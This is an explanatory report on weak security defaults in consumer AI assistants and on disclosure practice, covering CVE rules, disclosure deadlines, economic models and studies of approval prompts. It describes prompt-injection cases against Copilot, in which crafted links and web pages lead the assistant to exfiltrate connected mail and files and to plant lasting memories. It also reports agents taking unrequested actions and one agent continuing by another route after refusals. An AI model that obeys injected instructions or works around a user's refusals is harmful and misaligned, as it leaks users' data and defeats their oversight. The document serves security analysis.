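# Weak security defaults in consumer AI products, and how disclosure norms shape what users learn about flaws

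## How flaws in AI assistants are reported, fixed and published

An **AI assistant**, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Microsoft Copilot, is a product that uses a language model to answer requests and may read web pages or its user's mail and files. An **agent** is an AI assistant that can also act, for example by running commands, clicking in a browser or sending messages. Many AI assistants are now agents. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version, can send email, create files and change calendars, according to The Hacker News.

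An AI product's **defaults**, the settings it has when the user changes nothing, largely determine what it can access when someone first opens it. A default may let the assistant remember its user long term, open any web address, or act without asking first. Users can seldom discover a weak default themselves. They learn of it if someone finds and reports the weakness, the vendor agrees that it is one, and someone publishes it.

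A **vulnerability** is a weakness that lets someone break a product's security, for example by reading data they should not see. The term **flaw** is broader and covers any condition that lets a system break its safety or security policy, whether or not an attacker is involved. An agent that deletes the wrong folder has a flaw even if nobody tricked it. **Jailbreaks** and **prompt injections** are specific to language models. In a jailbreak, users get a model to produce what its maker meant it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone places text in content the assistant reads, such as a web page or an email, and the assistant follows it as an instruction. The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection.

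### Why prompt injection is hard to remove

Older software has a similar problem, but there it has a good remedy. If a website inserts a visitor's text directly into a database command, the database may run that text as part of the command. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the data cannot become a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the vendor's instructions, the user's request and the text of an email as one stream, and computes its reply from all of it. Developers can put markers around the email and train the model to ignore any instructions between them. This makes a successful injection less likely, but the model still has to interpret the markers and sometimes gets them wrong.

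Vendors therefore also try to limit the damage a prompt injection can do. They can require the user to click before the assistant acts, or stop the assistant from contacting unknown addresses. Many of these limits are settings, so the amount of damage possible depends on the defaults.

The limits also fail, as several cases in Copilot show. The Next Web lists EchoLeak, which the company Aim Security disclosed in 2025, Reprompt, which Microsoft patched in January 2026, and SearchLeak, which became public that June. Each gave an attacker a way to extract data from Copilot. Another case followed in August, and in December the security company Cato described three more, together called ReLeak, in the workplace version. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that Microsoft had fixed all three between 17 September and 15 November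 and that Cato knew of no real attacks, though a documented block on outgoing traffic had failed. Each repair closed one route but did not stop Copilot from mixing instructions with data.

### The path of a report

**Coordinated disclosure** is the practice of reporting a flaw privately, giving the vendor time to fix it, and then publishing it. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has coordinated such reports since 1988. Its *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the process more loosely, as someone finding a vulnerability and asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is no one.

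Flaws may be found by people working for security companies, universities or the vendor itself, or by ordinary users. The finder can keep quiet, sell the information, publish it at once or report it. That choice depends largely on the vendor's **vulnerability disclosure policy**, its public statement of how to report flaws and what it will do with reports. Some vendors also run a **bug bounty**, a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports. The programme's **scope** is the range of products and kinds of flaw for which it accepts reports. It may also offer a **safe harbour**, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith. A law can provide this protection too. A finder who fears a lawsuit, or whose discovery falls outside the scope, may drop the matter without telling anyone.

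The vendor's staff triage each report by trying to reproduce the problem, judging whether it is a flaw and how serious it is, and passing it to whoever can fix it. Vendors commonly acknowledge a report within 24 to 48 hours, according to CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy*. They differ over which flaws they accept. If a vendor refuses a report, the information goes no further unless the finder publishes it.

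Someone who reports a flaw and gets no reply can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, whose staff check the report, try to reach the vendor and plan a publication date. The staff turn away some valid reports because the severity is low or time is short, according to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*. CERT/CC also says that some reporters who face a silent vendor give notice and publish on their own.

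If the vendor accepts the report, it decides how and when to fix the flaw and whether to issue a **security advisory**, a public notice saying what the flaw is, which versions have it and what users should do. The advisory often includes a **CVE**, a public identifier for one vulnerability, which security tools use to find affected software, and a **CVSS** score, which rates the vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10. In CERT/CC's sequence, the CVE record then goes to the public and to the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue. Companies have staff and software that monitor these records. Most people at home have neither, so they learn about the flaw only if the vendor writes to them or the press reports it.

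### Deadlines

A weakness of private reporting is that the vendor can do nothing about the report. This led to a long dispute during the 1990s over when to publish flaws. Many vendors wanted them kept secret at least until a fix existed. Advocates of "full disclosure" posted everything they found to public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, often with working attack code. They argued that attackers might already know about the flaws and that vendors fixed them only under pressure.

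Coordinated disclosure with a deadline is a compromise between immediate publication and secrecy. CERT/CC (2000) announced on Bugtraq that from 9 October 2000 it would publish the vulnerabilities it received 45 days after the first report, with or without a patch. Government Technology reported at the time that CERT/CC would still withhold exploits, the code that shows how to use a flaw. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps the 45-day deadline and the reasoning behind it. Announcing flaws needlessly may harm the public, but if no responsible channel leads to publication, people who find flaws often feel that they must publish them to make the vendor act. CERT/CC shortens the period when attackers are already using a flaw, lengthens it when the fix requires changing a technical standard, and does not promise to publish everything.

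Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. From 2021, under its *90+30 policy*, it waited another 30 days if the vendor patched in time, so that users could install the patch. The team dropped the extra month on 13 November 2026 because, according to Silvanovich (2026) in *Policy and Disclosure*, attackers with language models can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details after a patch protects nobody. She adds that several people, some of them malicious, are now more likely to find the same bug. The details therefore come out after 90 days whether or not a fix exists, and the period will shrink to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, as Arghire (2026) also reports in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure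 Deadline*. For flaws that attackers are already exploiting, the limit is seven days.

CERT/CC takes the opposite view of short deadlines. In its policy, it calls 45 days "a pretty tough deadline" for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter one would help. For AI assistants, the case for short deadlines depends partly on where the software runs. When a vendor fixes its own servers, attackers get no patch to study, so Silvanovich's argument about patches is much weaker, though her argument about several people finding the same bug still applies.

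Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero also publicly names the vendor, the product and the disclosure deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, before any fix exists. Users then know that the product has a flaw, but not what it is.

These periods are promises that finders and coordinators make about their own conduct. They don't bind vendors, and anyone else may wait longer. CERT/CC describes 45 to 90 days as the normal range and advises both sides to treat a stated deadline as the start of a negotiation.

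### Who may assign a CVE

The CVE Program, a voluntary international scheme, authorises organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) to assign CVE identifiers. Many CNAs are vendors, such as Microsoft, that assign identifiers to vulnerabilities in their own products. The program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, give the CNA with the most appropriate scope, usually the vendor, the right of first refusal to assign an identifier.

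After a refusal, the next step depends on whether the flaw is already public. If it is public and the vendor declines or stays silent for 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, the Root must, within 72 hours of learning of the refusal, direct another CNA to assign a number. If the flaw is still private and the vendor denies that it is a vulnerability, the finder has to go through a dispute procedure. MITRE, a US non-profit that assigns numbers as a last resort, does not publish records for undisclosed flaws. A finder who disagrees with a vendor therefore has a stronger position after publishing, which creates an incentive to publish even though the system prefers coordination.

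Under the CVE Program's rules, CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, especially if a default allows direct exploitation or causes behaviour that users would not expect from the documentation. They may decline if the default is consistently well documented and widely known, so a vendor can strengthen its case against a CVE listing by describing a risky setting plainly and leaving it on. The CVE Program acknowledges that such decisions invite disputes. CNAs should also not count the mere bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability. A filter that catches some injected prompts arguably fits that description, so a CNA could refuse to assign a CVE number for a bypass, though it may not refuse solely because the product is AI.

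A CVE record must name an affected product, give the type or cause of the vulnerability, describe it in prose and link to at least one other public page about it. It does not have to include how many people the flaw exposed or whether anyone took their data.

### Hosted and installed products

A **hosted product**, such as ChatGPT in a browser, runs on the vendor's servers, so one fix reaches every user at once. An **installed product**, such as the open-source personal agent OpenClaw, runs on the user's device, where old versions stay exposed until someone updates them. Only users of installed products have to act after a fix is released, so they need the advisory.

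For a long time the industry assumed that users of hosted products didn't need to be told about flaws. In 2018, the CVE Program's *CVE Counting Rules* barred identifiers for flaws that existed only in an online service under the vendor's full control. According to Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024), cloud companies generally disclosed nothing unless customers had to act. In that post Microsoft committed to issuing CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers don't need to do anything. The CVE rules had just changed in the same direction. Under the new rules, CVE Numbering Authorities should disclose a vulnerability if it could cause significant harm, or if it requires action or a risk assessment by others. Records for purely hosted products carry a tag so that administrators who want only a list of things to patch can filter them out.

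Microsoft argues that openness about repaired flaws lets the company and its partners learn. Users also have reason to want it, because a repair stops further leaks but does not recover data that has already leaked. Someone whose assistant could read a mailbox containing passwords may want to change them, look for misuse, or disconnect the mailbox. However, Microsoft's commitment to disclosure covers only critical flaws, so it can repair a lesser flaw in a hosted assistant without a public record.

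### The Copilot case of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 Varonis, which sells data-security software, published a finding about Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes three weaknesses in combination. Clicking a crafted link to the real Copilot site could make the assistant carry out an attacker's instructions in the user's session without confirmation. Copilot could then collect data from accounts the user had connected, such as Gmail, Google Drive, Calendar or OneDrive, and send it to an outside server. Separately, a malicious web page could plant lasting instructions in Copilot's memory when a user asked for a summary of the page. The researchers found the attack by asking Copilot why such an attack would fail, and its answers included a feature that Microsoft had not documented.

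Varonis reported the flaw to Microsoft in December 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its servers on 18 August 2026, between 230 and 260 days later, and Varonis published its report the same day. Under CERT/CC's usual rule, the details would have been public by mid-February, and under Project Zero's 90-day rule, by the end of March. Neither the report nor the advisory explains the delay.

Microsoft also issued a short advisory that day, CVE-2026-24301. Microsoft wrote that it had "fully mitigated" the vulnerability, that users had nothing to do, and that it was publishing the CVE "to provide further transparency". It separately credited one of its employees, an independent researcher, and Lior Adar of Varonis. If the three found the flaw independently, as the separate credits suggest, this is the situation that worries Silvanovich, and for eight months users' safety depended on no attacker finding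 it too.

Copilot's users could also read about the case in the press and on public-interest sites. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* and PC Gamer's *Copilot was bamboozled into revealing how to hack itself* covered it for a general audience, and the United Nations University (UNU) published a plain explanation. Together, these sources answered most of the questions a user might have.

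| Question | Public answer | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Which product? | Copilot Personal, on the web | Microsoft, Varonis, UNU |
| How serious? | "Critical" on Microsoft's scale; CVSS 8.8 | Microsoft |
| What could an attacker reach? | Connected mail, files and calendar; past chats; Copilot's memory | Varonis |
| Did attackers use it? | No known case | Microsoft, Varonis |
| How long had Microsoft known? | Since December 2025 | Varonis, TechRadar, UNU |
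| Is there anything to do? | No | Microsoft, TechRadar |
| Could anything remain after an attack? | Yes, planted memories, until the user deletes them | Varonis, UNU |
| How many people did it expose? | No figure | None of these |

A server repair replaces the faulty software for everyone, but a planted instruction is part of the user's stored data and might remain. Varonis found that such entries survive a password change and a new login. Microsoft did not mention memory in its advisory. It called the problem "information disclosure", although in the CVSS score it also rated the possible damage to data integrity as high. A user who read only the advisory had no reason to open Copilot's memory settings. UNU told its readers that reviewing and resetting the memory was the only reliable way to clear planted entries.

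Nobody reported an attack, so the practical risk may well have been small. But Varonis was poorly placed to see one. By its own account, the theft would look like ordinary Copilot traffic, and a planted memory would leave no log entry for security tools to flag. Microsoft, which runs the servers, could presumably tell more, but in the advisory it only marked the flaw "Exploited:No" and did not explain how it had checked.

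Users who relied on second-hand accounts also had to work out which Copilot each account referred to. Privacy Guides' *Windows Copilot Hacks Itself to Steal Your Data in a Single Click* (2026) described Copilot's access to the reader's computer, whereas Varonis had tested connected online accounts and Copilot's own stored data. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) added the workplace version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, to the affected products. UNU explicitly excluded that version, and Microsoft listed only "Copilot Web" as affected.

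## Why weak defaults persist, in theory and experiment

Someone choosing between two AI assistants can compare their prices and try out their answers, but cannot easily compare their security. An afternoon's trial will not reveal whether an assistant obeys instructions hidden in an email. For more than fifty years, economists have studied markets like this one, in which sellers know more about quality than buyers do, and their work explains much about why vendors leave risky settings on.

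### Markets where buyers cannot judge quality

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the classic account, with used cars as its example. Owners know whether their car is good or a "lemon" (a bad car), but buyers can't tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price.

Akerlof showed that trade can stop entirely when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Suppose used cars are worth anywhere from nothing to $2 to their owners, with every value equally common, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer. If both sides had the same information, they would trade. But if only the owners know what each car is worth, then at a price of $1, those with cars worth more than $1 keep them. The remaining cars are worth an average of 50 cents to their owners and 75 cents to buyers, so buyers refuse to pay $1. If the price falls to 60 cents, owners withdraw more of the better cars,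 and the average value to a buyer drops to 45 cents. At any price, the cars on offer are worth less than that price to buyers on average, so nobody trades.

Only part of Akerlof's argument applies to AI assistants. Their market has not collapsed, since they have users and many are free. A vendor may also not know its product's flaws, whereas Akerlof's owners know their cars. But if customers can't see how secure a product is, vendors can't charge more for better security and lose few customers by skimping on it. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson used the same argument to explain why bad security products tend to drive out good ones.

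Akerlof also described remedies. A guarantee moves the risk from buyer to seller. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by buying less from the company in future. Licensing sets a minimum standard, as it does for doctors. The brand remedy works only if customers learn about the failure, which for a hosted assistant depends almost entirely on disclosure. It can even penalize disclosure, because a vendor that publishes every flaw may look worse to a casual buyer than one that publishes none.

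Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying product security, the vendor pays the independent evaluator. Anderson argued that vendors therefore shop around for the evaluator who will ask the fewest questions. He reported that the scheme had not proved satisfactory in any of the half-dozen or so disputed cases he had worked on.

### Shipping first and securing later

Anderson's better-known argument is that in markets that tend toward one dominant firm, a vendor gains more by releasing a product early than by making it secure. Markets for information products tend this way because many of these products become more valuable as more people use them, cost a lot to develop but almost nothing to copy, and are expensive for customers to switch away from. Anderson summed up the resulting attitude as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" and called it perfectly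 rational in many markets.

A vendor in that position also has to attract outside developers, and strict security makes developers' work harder. Microsoft shipped Windows 95 and 98 with little or no security support. Windows NT had access controls, but most applications bypassed them by running with administrator privileges. Users bore the consequences of the weak security in all these systems.

A similar pressure applies to AI assistants. They become more useful as they connect to more mailboxes, calendars and shops, but every confirmation step makes those connections more tedious to use. It is less clear that assistants have strong network effects, because one person's ChatGPT does not obviously improve when a neighbour signs up, and people can use two assistants side by side. Stored memories and connected accounts still make it harder to leave. Anderson argued from examples rather than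 measurements, and applying the argument to AI relies on analogy.

Firmer evidence supports Anderson's point about who bears the loss. When a customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal in the United States, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security. Unless the law provides otherwise, a vendor whose default setting leaks a mailbox is closer to the British bank, because the mailbox's owner suffers the loss and can seldom show where the leak occurred.

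### The best time to disclose

A body such as CERT/CC can push against these incentives by choosing how long to keep a flaw secret. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models that choice. In the model, a planner acting for the public decides how long the flaw will stay secret, and the vendor then decides when to release a patch. The vendor typically patches later than would be best for society, because it does not bear all of its customers' losses. The planner therefore does best to shorten the secrecy period, which pushes the vendor to patch sooner. But a vendor may miss a short deadline, and attackers then learn of the flaw before users have a fix.

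Products already in use can remain vulnerable after a fix is released. In *Network Security*, Choi, Fershtman and Gandal considered a firm that announces a flaw together with an update. The update protects only the customers who install it, while the announcement helps attackers work out the flaw and use it against those who don't.

### A worked illustration

The following model puts these arguments together. It is an illustration with invented figures, not an estimate for any company.

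Suppose a vendor has fixed a flaw in the newest version of an installed assistant and must decide whether to tell anyone. Silence costs the vendor money only if someone exposes it. Let *p* be the chance of that, *L* the vendor's loss if it happens, and *R* the cost of publishing, which includes bad press and lost sales. A vendor that considers only its own money publishes if

*pL* > *R*.

With *p* = 0.1, *L* = $10 million and *R* = $2 million, silence has an expected cost of $1 million and publishing costs $2 million. The vendor therefore stays silent and saves $1 million. If each of the 50,000 people still running the old version has a 1% chance of losing $10,000, their expected losses are 50,000 × 0.01 × $10,000 = $5 million, five times what the vendor saves.

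A finder with a deadline can reverse the vendor's decision. If Project Zero will publish after 90 days whatever the vendor does, *p* is 1 and silence costs $10 million. Liability can also reverse it. Suppose publishing would prevent all of the users' losses, and a court would make a silent vendor repay a share of them. Silence then costs $1 million plus that share of $5 million, so the vendor does better to publish once the share exceeds one fifth.

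In practice, publishing would not prevent all the losses, because some people never update. Suppose the announcement also doubles the risk for those people, from 1% to 2%, because attackers now know where to look. If 60% of users update, the remaining 20,000 face expected losses of $4 million, which is still less than the $5 million expected without an announcement. If only 40% update, the remaining 30,000 face expected losses of $6 million, and the announcement has made users as a group worse off. With these figures, publishing reduces total losses only if more than half of users update.

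The size of *p* depends partly on whether a second person finds the flaw. Anderson imagined a product with a million bugs and a defender who finds 100,000 of them in a year. The chance that those include the one bug an attacker has found is only 10%. By the same reasoning, a vendor that keeps quiet about one flaw can expect it to stay hidden for some time. But Silvanovich observed that several people are now more likely to find the same bug, which would raise both the vendor's risk from silence and the users' 1%.

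The result changes for a hosted product, because the repair leaves no outdated installs. The $5 million risk disappears whether or not the vendor announces anything, and an announcement no longer endangers slow updaters. Only the harm from earlier attacks remains. If attackers took data from 200 people before the repair, and each could still avoid a $5,000 loss by changing passwords, those people could together lose $1 million if the vendor stays silent.

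Silence about a repaired hosted flaw does users less damage, but the vendor also has less incentive to disclose the flaw. Outsiders have no patch to study, so *p* might fall to 0.02, which would lower the vendor's expected cost of silence to $200,000.

| | Installed product | Hosted product, after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated copies | 50,000 | 0 |
| Vendor's expected cost of silence | $1 million | $200,000 |
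| Vendor's cost of publishing | $2 million | $2 million |
| Users' losses at stake | $5 million | $1 million |

Microsoft published an advisory about Copilot in August, although users had nothing to install. That fits the model, because Varonis was about to publish and *p* was close to 1. It fits equally well with Microsoft's promise to issue CVEs for critical cloud flaws, so this case doesn't show whether the promise or Varonis's plan to publish mattered.

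The same inequality applies to the choice of default. If *p* is the chance that a permissive setting causes a scandal, *L* the cost of the scandal and *R* the business lost by making the assistant less convenient, the vendor tightens the setting only if *pL* exceeds *R*. The model leaves out much, including engineers who act on conscience, customers who reward candour, and the likelihood that a cover-up makes *L* larger.

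### Whether disclosure speeds up patches

A study of ordinary software gives some support to the prediction that publicity hurries vendors. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, combined records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus to compare how quickly vendors released patches before and after a flaw became public. At any given moment, a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch if the flaw was public.

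In an earlier version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) found that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. They also found that vendors patched severe flaws faster, and that open-source vendors were quicker than others. Vendors responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC had handled, perhaps because CERT/CC had better contacts with them or because they valued its analysis.

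These results are observational, and people may publish the flaws that vendors would have fixed quickly anyway. The outcome measured is the release of a patch, which protects users only once they install it. Still, a difference this large would be hard to explain away entirely.

A later finding appears to conflict with this result. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports that the companies Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute examined 473 flaws that attackers had used. They concluded that publishing exploits before a patch existed gave criminals a head start and did not make companies treat the problem as urgent. The sample contained only flaws that attackers went on to use, so it can't show how often early publication prevented an attack. A disclosure may also describe a flaw without supplying an exploit, so the two results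 are compatible if a description is enough to pressure a vendor and attack code mainly adds danger.

No comparable measurement appears to exist for AI assistants, so applying the 29-day figure to ChatGPT or Copilot would be a guess. Such a measurement would be hard to make because a vendor can fix a hosted assistant without leaving a dated patch for outsiders to count.

### Whether users change default settings

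The economics would matter less if users switched risky settings off, but to do that they have to know the settings exist. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened a representative sample of 3,270 British adults in the summer of 2024 and found that about 36% used a chatbot at least weekly. Most of the 906 regular users whose answers they analysed did not know that vendors could train models on their data, or that they could opt out.

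This measures what people know rather than which settings they use, but people who have never heard of an opt-out are unlikely to have used it, so the vendor's default presumably applied to most of them. Up to a third of the regular users also behaved in ways that might enable an attack, such as giving a chatbot material from someone else, which may contain a prompt injection, or connecting it to other programs. The answers are self-reported and predate the agents that now act in people's mail and browsers.

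Users of newer products may be no better informed. In *PrivWeb* (2025), a study of agents that operate websites, participants were unsure what the agents did with their data and had not read the privacy policies. How many people keep an AI assistant's default security settings is still an open question, which the vendors could answer from their own records.

### Whether approval prompts protect people

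Many agents ask permission before they act, and vendors often treat this as the cautious default. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well it works for people outside the software industry. In August 2026, 113 American adults supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 18 actions, 11 of which the day's tasks required. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested.

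One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model had screened the actions in advance. It let eight run and passed ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, which were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | Model screens first | User sets rules first |
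|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Even participants who had to decide on every action allowed two in five of the unrequested ones. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Participants spent about eight seconds on each prompt.

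Some of those approvals were probably sensible. Thirty of the 34 people in the first group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. It is harder to see why 12 of the 34 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, or why seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling. The outcomes in this group matched the preferences people had stated beforehand only about three quarters of the time.

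Surprisingly, the third group, who wrote their own rules, had less protection than people who answered every prompt, mainly because they put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the agent's requests. Participants explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. The "never" rules blocked 31 actions without needing anyone's attention, but people chose "never" only 16 times.

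The approval rate may be high partly because cautious people who chose "never" saw no further prompts in that category, leaving more permissive people to answer the rest. That can't explain the whole result, since the group also blocked fewer unrequested actions in total. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference from the first group remained statistically reliable, but the difference from the second did not. Yan also recruited some late participants only for the third group, so the assignment was not fully random.

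A "never" rule can also fail for a technical reason, because the software must recognise the forbidden action. In a separate test, Yan used a language model to sort agents' tools by what they could do. This method let through 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

The experiment was artificial. Participants spent about 11 minutes on it and had none of their own money or messages at risk. The agent overstepped on its own, and no attacker tried to make its requests look innocent. Actual users have more to lose, which might make them more careful, but they also face prompts every day. Designers should still worry that participants in all three groups, including the one that blocked the least, reported a high degree of control.

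### How repeated prompts lose their effect

Yan's participants made at most 18 decisions. A person who uses an agent for work may face hundreds in a session, and the evidence on what happens at that volume comes mostly from software developers rather than consumers.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. The user's review of the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved everything in advance, sometimes through what developers call "YOLO mode", which lets the agent act without asking. In 31 cases, some of them also among the 80, the approval prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is inside. The reports cover only things that went wrong, so they can't show how often people approve actions without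 harm. They do suggest that users may turn off a vendor's cautious default because it interrupts them too often.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval of an agent's requests may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline just as easily as growing trust. One interviewee had refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the interviewee could no longer tell whether it respected the limit. Anthropic introduced an automatic mode in Claude Code, its coding agent, partly to reduce approval fatigue, while GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex let users approve an action once or for a whole session. Users may pay more attention to prompts when they see fewer of them, but a broad approval also covers actions they have not yet seen. Vendors and researchers also disagree about what some prompts mean, such as the one that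 asks a developer to trust a project folder.

There seems to be no study that follows ordinary users of an AI assistant for weeks and records how their answers to its prompts change. Without one, nobody can say how quickly consumers stop reading the prompts, or whether rarer and clearer prompts would keep their effect.

### Whether people act on security notices

There is even less evidence on notices. In the worked model, an announcement helped the users of an installed assistant only if at least half of them updated. It is unknown whether that many would, or what effect a notice's wording or channel would have. Yan tested prompts that interrupt users before an action and require an answer. A security advisory does neither, so Yan's results don't necessarily apply to advisories.

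Hosted products need different measurements, because users have no update to install. Microsoft could presumably count how many people reviewed Copilot's memory after 18 August, and compare those who received a direct message about it with those who did not.

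## Weak defaults found in consumer AI products

In 2025 and 2026, researchers and journalists found private chats, account keys and children's conversations exposed in AI products already in use. Weak defaults caused only some of these exposures; others came from coding errors, and in a few cases the user had pressed the button that published the chat.

One way to tell a weak default from a coding error or a user's mistake is to consider what would have prevented the exposure. If a different starting setting alone would have been enough, the cause was a weak default. If the code would have had to change, it was a coding error. It was the user's mistake only if the product did what the user chose and had made the choice clear. The distinction affects disclosure because a vendor can defend a default as intended behaviour, but can hardly defend a bug that way.

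### Databases that anyone could read

Chat & Ask AI, a phone app from the Turkish company Codeway, lets people use language models from several companies. In early 2026, 404 Media reported that a researcher known as Harry had gained access to about 300 million messages from more than 25 million of its users, including some who had asked the app about suicide.

Codeway kept the chats in Firebase, a Google service that many developers use instead of running their own servers. Developers write the rules that determine who can read their data. Codeway's rules let anyone signed in to the database read the chats, and outsiders could easily register as users. Codeway closed the gap in all its apps within hours of Harry's report.

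This was a weak default, since stricter rules would have protected the same app. But users could neither see nor change the rules, so advice to "check your settings" would not have helped them.

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and people mostly watch, had a similar problem. In February 2026, the cloud-security company Wiz reported finding that anyone could read and change the site's database. The database held 35,000 email addresses, private messages between agents, and about 1.5 million keys that gave control of agents' accounts. The site ran on Supabase, a database service that lets a website show its access key to every visitor. This is safe only if the developer has restricted which rows the key can reach, and Moltbook had no such restriction. Moltbook fixed the problem within hours, with help from Wiz.

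Write access made this worse than an ordinary leak. An outsider could have planted prompt injections by editing posts that thousands of agents were reading. Some of those agents had access to their owners' mail and files.

Bondu sells a stuffed toy that talks with children through a language model. Wired reported in January 2026 that two researchers, Joseph Thacker and Joel Margolis, had signed in to Bondu's web portal for parents and staff with an ordinary Google account and found they could read other families' chats. The company confirmed that the portal exposed more than 50,000 transcripts, nearly every conversation children had had with the toys. The researchers could also see children's names and birth dates.

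Bondu took the portal down within minutes of hearing from them and reopened it the next day with proper checks. Its chief executive said the company had found no sign that anyone else had accessed the portal and had written to all active users about its security protocols. It is unclear whether that message told parents that a stranger could have read what their children said to the toy.

Bondu's case is harder to classify. The portal checked that a visitor had a Google account, but not that the account belonged to the right parent, and parents could do nothing about this. The cause was a weak default if the second check existed and someone had left it off, or a coding error if nobody had written it, which seems more likely.

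### Sharing settings that made private chats public

In the summer of 2025, people who shared a ChatGPT conversation by link could tick a box to make it "discoverable". Smaller text explained that the chat might then appear in web searches. At the end of July, Fast Company reported finding about 4,500 such chats in Google's search results, some with details of people's health and relationships. A researcher later collected nearly 100,000, according to 404 Media. OpenAI removed the option within about a day of the first report and worked with search engines to remove the listings. Its security chief said on X that the feature was a short-lived experiment and had given people too many chances to share things by accident.

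The default was safe, since a chat stayed private unless its owner created a link, and the link stayed out of search engines unless the owner ticked a box marking it "discoverable". But the choice was apparently not clear enough for the exposures to count simply as users' mistakes. Someone sending a chat to a friend could easily think the friend couldn't open it unless it was "discoverable". OpenAI conceded much of this when it explained why it removed the option.

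Meta's AI app, which launched in April 2025, included a public feed called Discover. In June, TechCrunch and others found people's medical questions, legal troubles and home addresses there, often under their real names. Meta replied that chats were private by default and appeared in the feed only if users chose to post them, which took more than one tap. It soon added a warning before posting. Nobody outside Meta knows how many people had posted without meaning to.

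Meta was right about the default for chats, but the share button's default audience was everyone. In most messaging apps, sharing something means sending it to chosen people. If Meta had made "only people I choose" the default, the same taps would have exposed far less. The exposure was due partly to this weak default and partly to user error, but no one has measured how much each contributed.

An earlier flaw in Meta's AI chatbot, which existed before the app, was clearly a coding error. Sandeep Hodkasia, a security researcher, found that he could obtain other people's prompts and the replies by changing a number in a request to Meta's servers, which did not check whether the prompts belonged to the person requesting them. TechCrunch reported that he told Meta in December 2024, that Meta fixed the flaw the following month and paid him $10,000, and that Meta found no evidence of abuse. The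 public learned of the flaw in July 2025, about six months after the fix, whereas anyone could see the problem with the Discover feed by opening the app.

### What Muse may do from first use

The permissions a product starts with matter more for an agent than for a chat app, because an agent can leak or misuse whatever it can reach, while a chat app can leak only what people type into it. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent for the general public, in the United States on 8 September 2026. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*, Muse has a browser, a file system and a terminal (a window for typing commands to the computer). These run on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, which Meta hosts in its data centres for each user. Muse can therefore do a great deal on its own machine from the start, but it can reach a user's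 mail or calendar only after the user connects them.

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes defaults that are mostly cautious. Muse asks before it sends an email or buys something. Users decide which apps it connects to, and whether it may only read their mail or also send it. Muse uses passwords without seeing them, and a separate program called Sentinel must approve anything sent from the machine to the internet. Users can also review a record of everything Muse has done.

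Other defaults are looser. Meta trains its models on users' interactions unless they opt out. Most of the British chatbot users surveyed by Grosse and Ebert in 2024 did not know that such opt-outs existed. Muse also remembers details mentioned only once and makes suggestions unprompted. Meta has promised to release a version of the virtual machine later in 2026 that is encrypted with a key only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it". The standard version evidently lacks that protection.

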